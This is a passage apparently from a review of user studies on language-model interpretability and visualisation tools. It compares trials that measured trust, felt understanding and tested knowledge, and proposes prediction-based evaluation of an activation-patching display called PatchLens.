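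This is a more useful result than a general rise in trust, but it has limits. The conflict was visible on the screen, and the study measured the trust people reported, not whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Many participants were also friends of the author. The display gives people something to check an answer against, but Martens does not claim that it explains why the model gave that answer.

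Knowing how models work may not be enough to improve such judgements. According to Lincroft and colleagues, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave people a short lesson on how a model works and its limitations. The lesson did not stop them from accepting incorrect recommendations, and they ignored correct ones more often. But Clerc and colleagues (2026) found that a two-hour workshop made students better at rephrasing questions and judging the answers. The two courses differed in more than length, so comparing them can't show why the results differed. The comparison does suggest that a quiz about transformers is a poor substitute for measuring what people do with a model's answers.

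### Predicting what the model will do

The trials of tools for examining language models measured different things, so their results don't add up to a single verdict on visualisation.

| Trial | People | Compared with | Liking and ease | Felt understanding | Tested knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincroft and colleagues | 61 non-experts | Transformer Explainer | Yes | Yes | 13 questions on how models generate text |
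| Cho and colleagues | 90 non-experts | Blog post, video | Yes | Yes | 7 questions on transformers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 605 adults | PDF, no tutorial | No | Yes | Scenarios about problems with AI |
| Eidt and Feldhus | 18 students | Nothing | Yes | Ratings of clarity | 9 questions on the displays |
| Li and colleagues | 12 students | Nothing | Yes | Yes | None |

None of the five papers reports how well people could predict the model's output on a new input. Judging whether an answer is correct, as in the work on trust, is a different skill. A person who knows geography can see that "Berlin" is the wrong city for the Eiffel Tower without being able to predict that the model would say it.

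*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) presents a framework for evaluating explanations, and its idea of testing understanding through prediction is easy to apply to PatchLens. Researchers could show one group the grids and patches for several pairs of prompts, and another group only the prompts and the answers. Both groups would predict the result of a new patch before running it. For example, they could say what happens when the activation from "Tower" replaces the one at "um" in "The Colosseum is in the country of".

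The choice of prompts would matter a great deal. Almost anyone would predict "Rome" for "The Colosseum is in the city of", because they know the answer and expect the model to know it too. Prompts on which the model makes a mistake, or on which an intervention changes its answer, would be more informative. Even if people liked the grids, if those who had them correctly predicted 62% of these outputs and those who didn't predicted 60%, the grids would have improved accuracy by two percentage points.

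A picture that greatly improved readers' predictions of a model's behaviour might still not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that colours punctuation whenever the model is wrong. It would help readers predict the model's mistakes without showing which words mattered.
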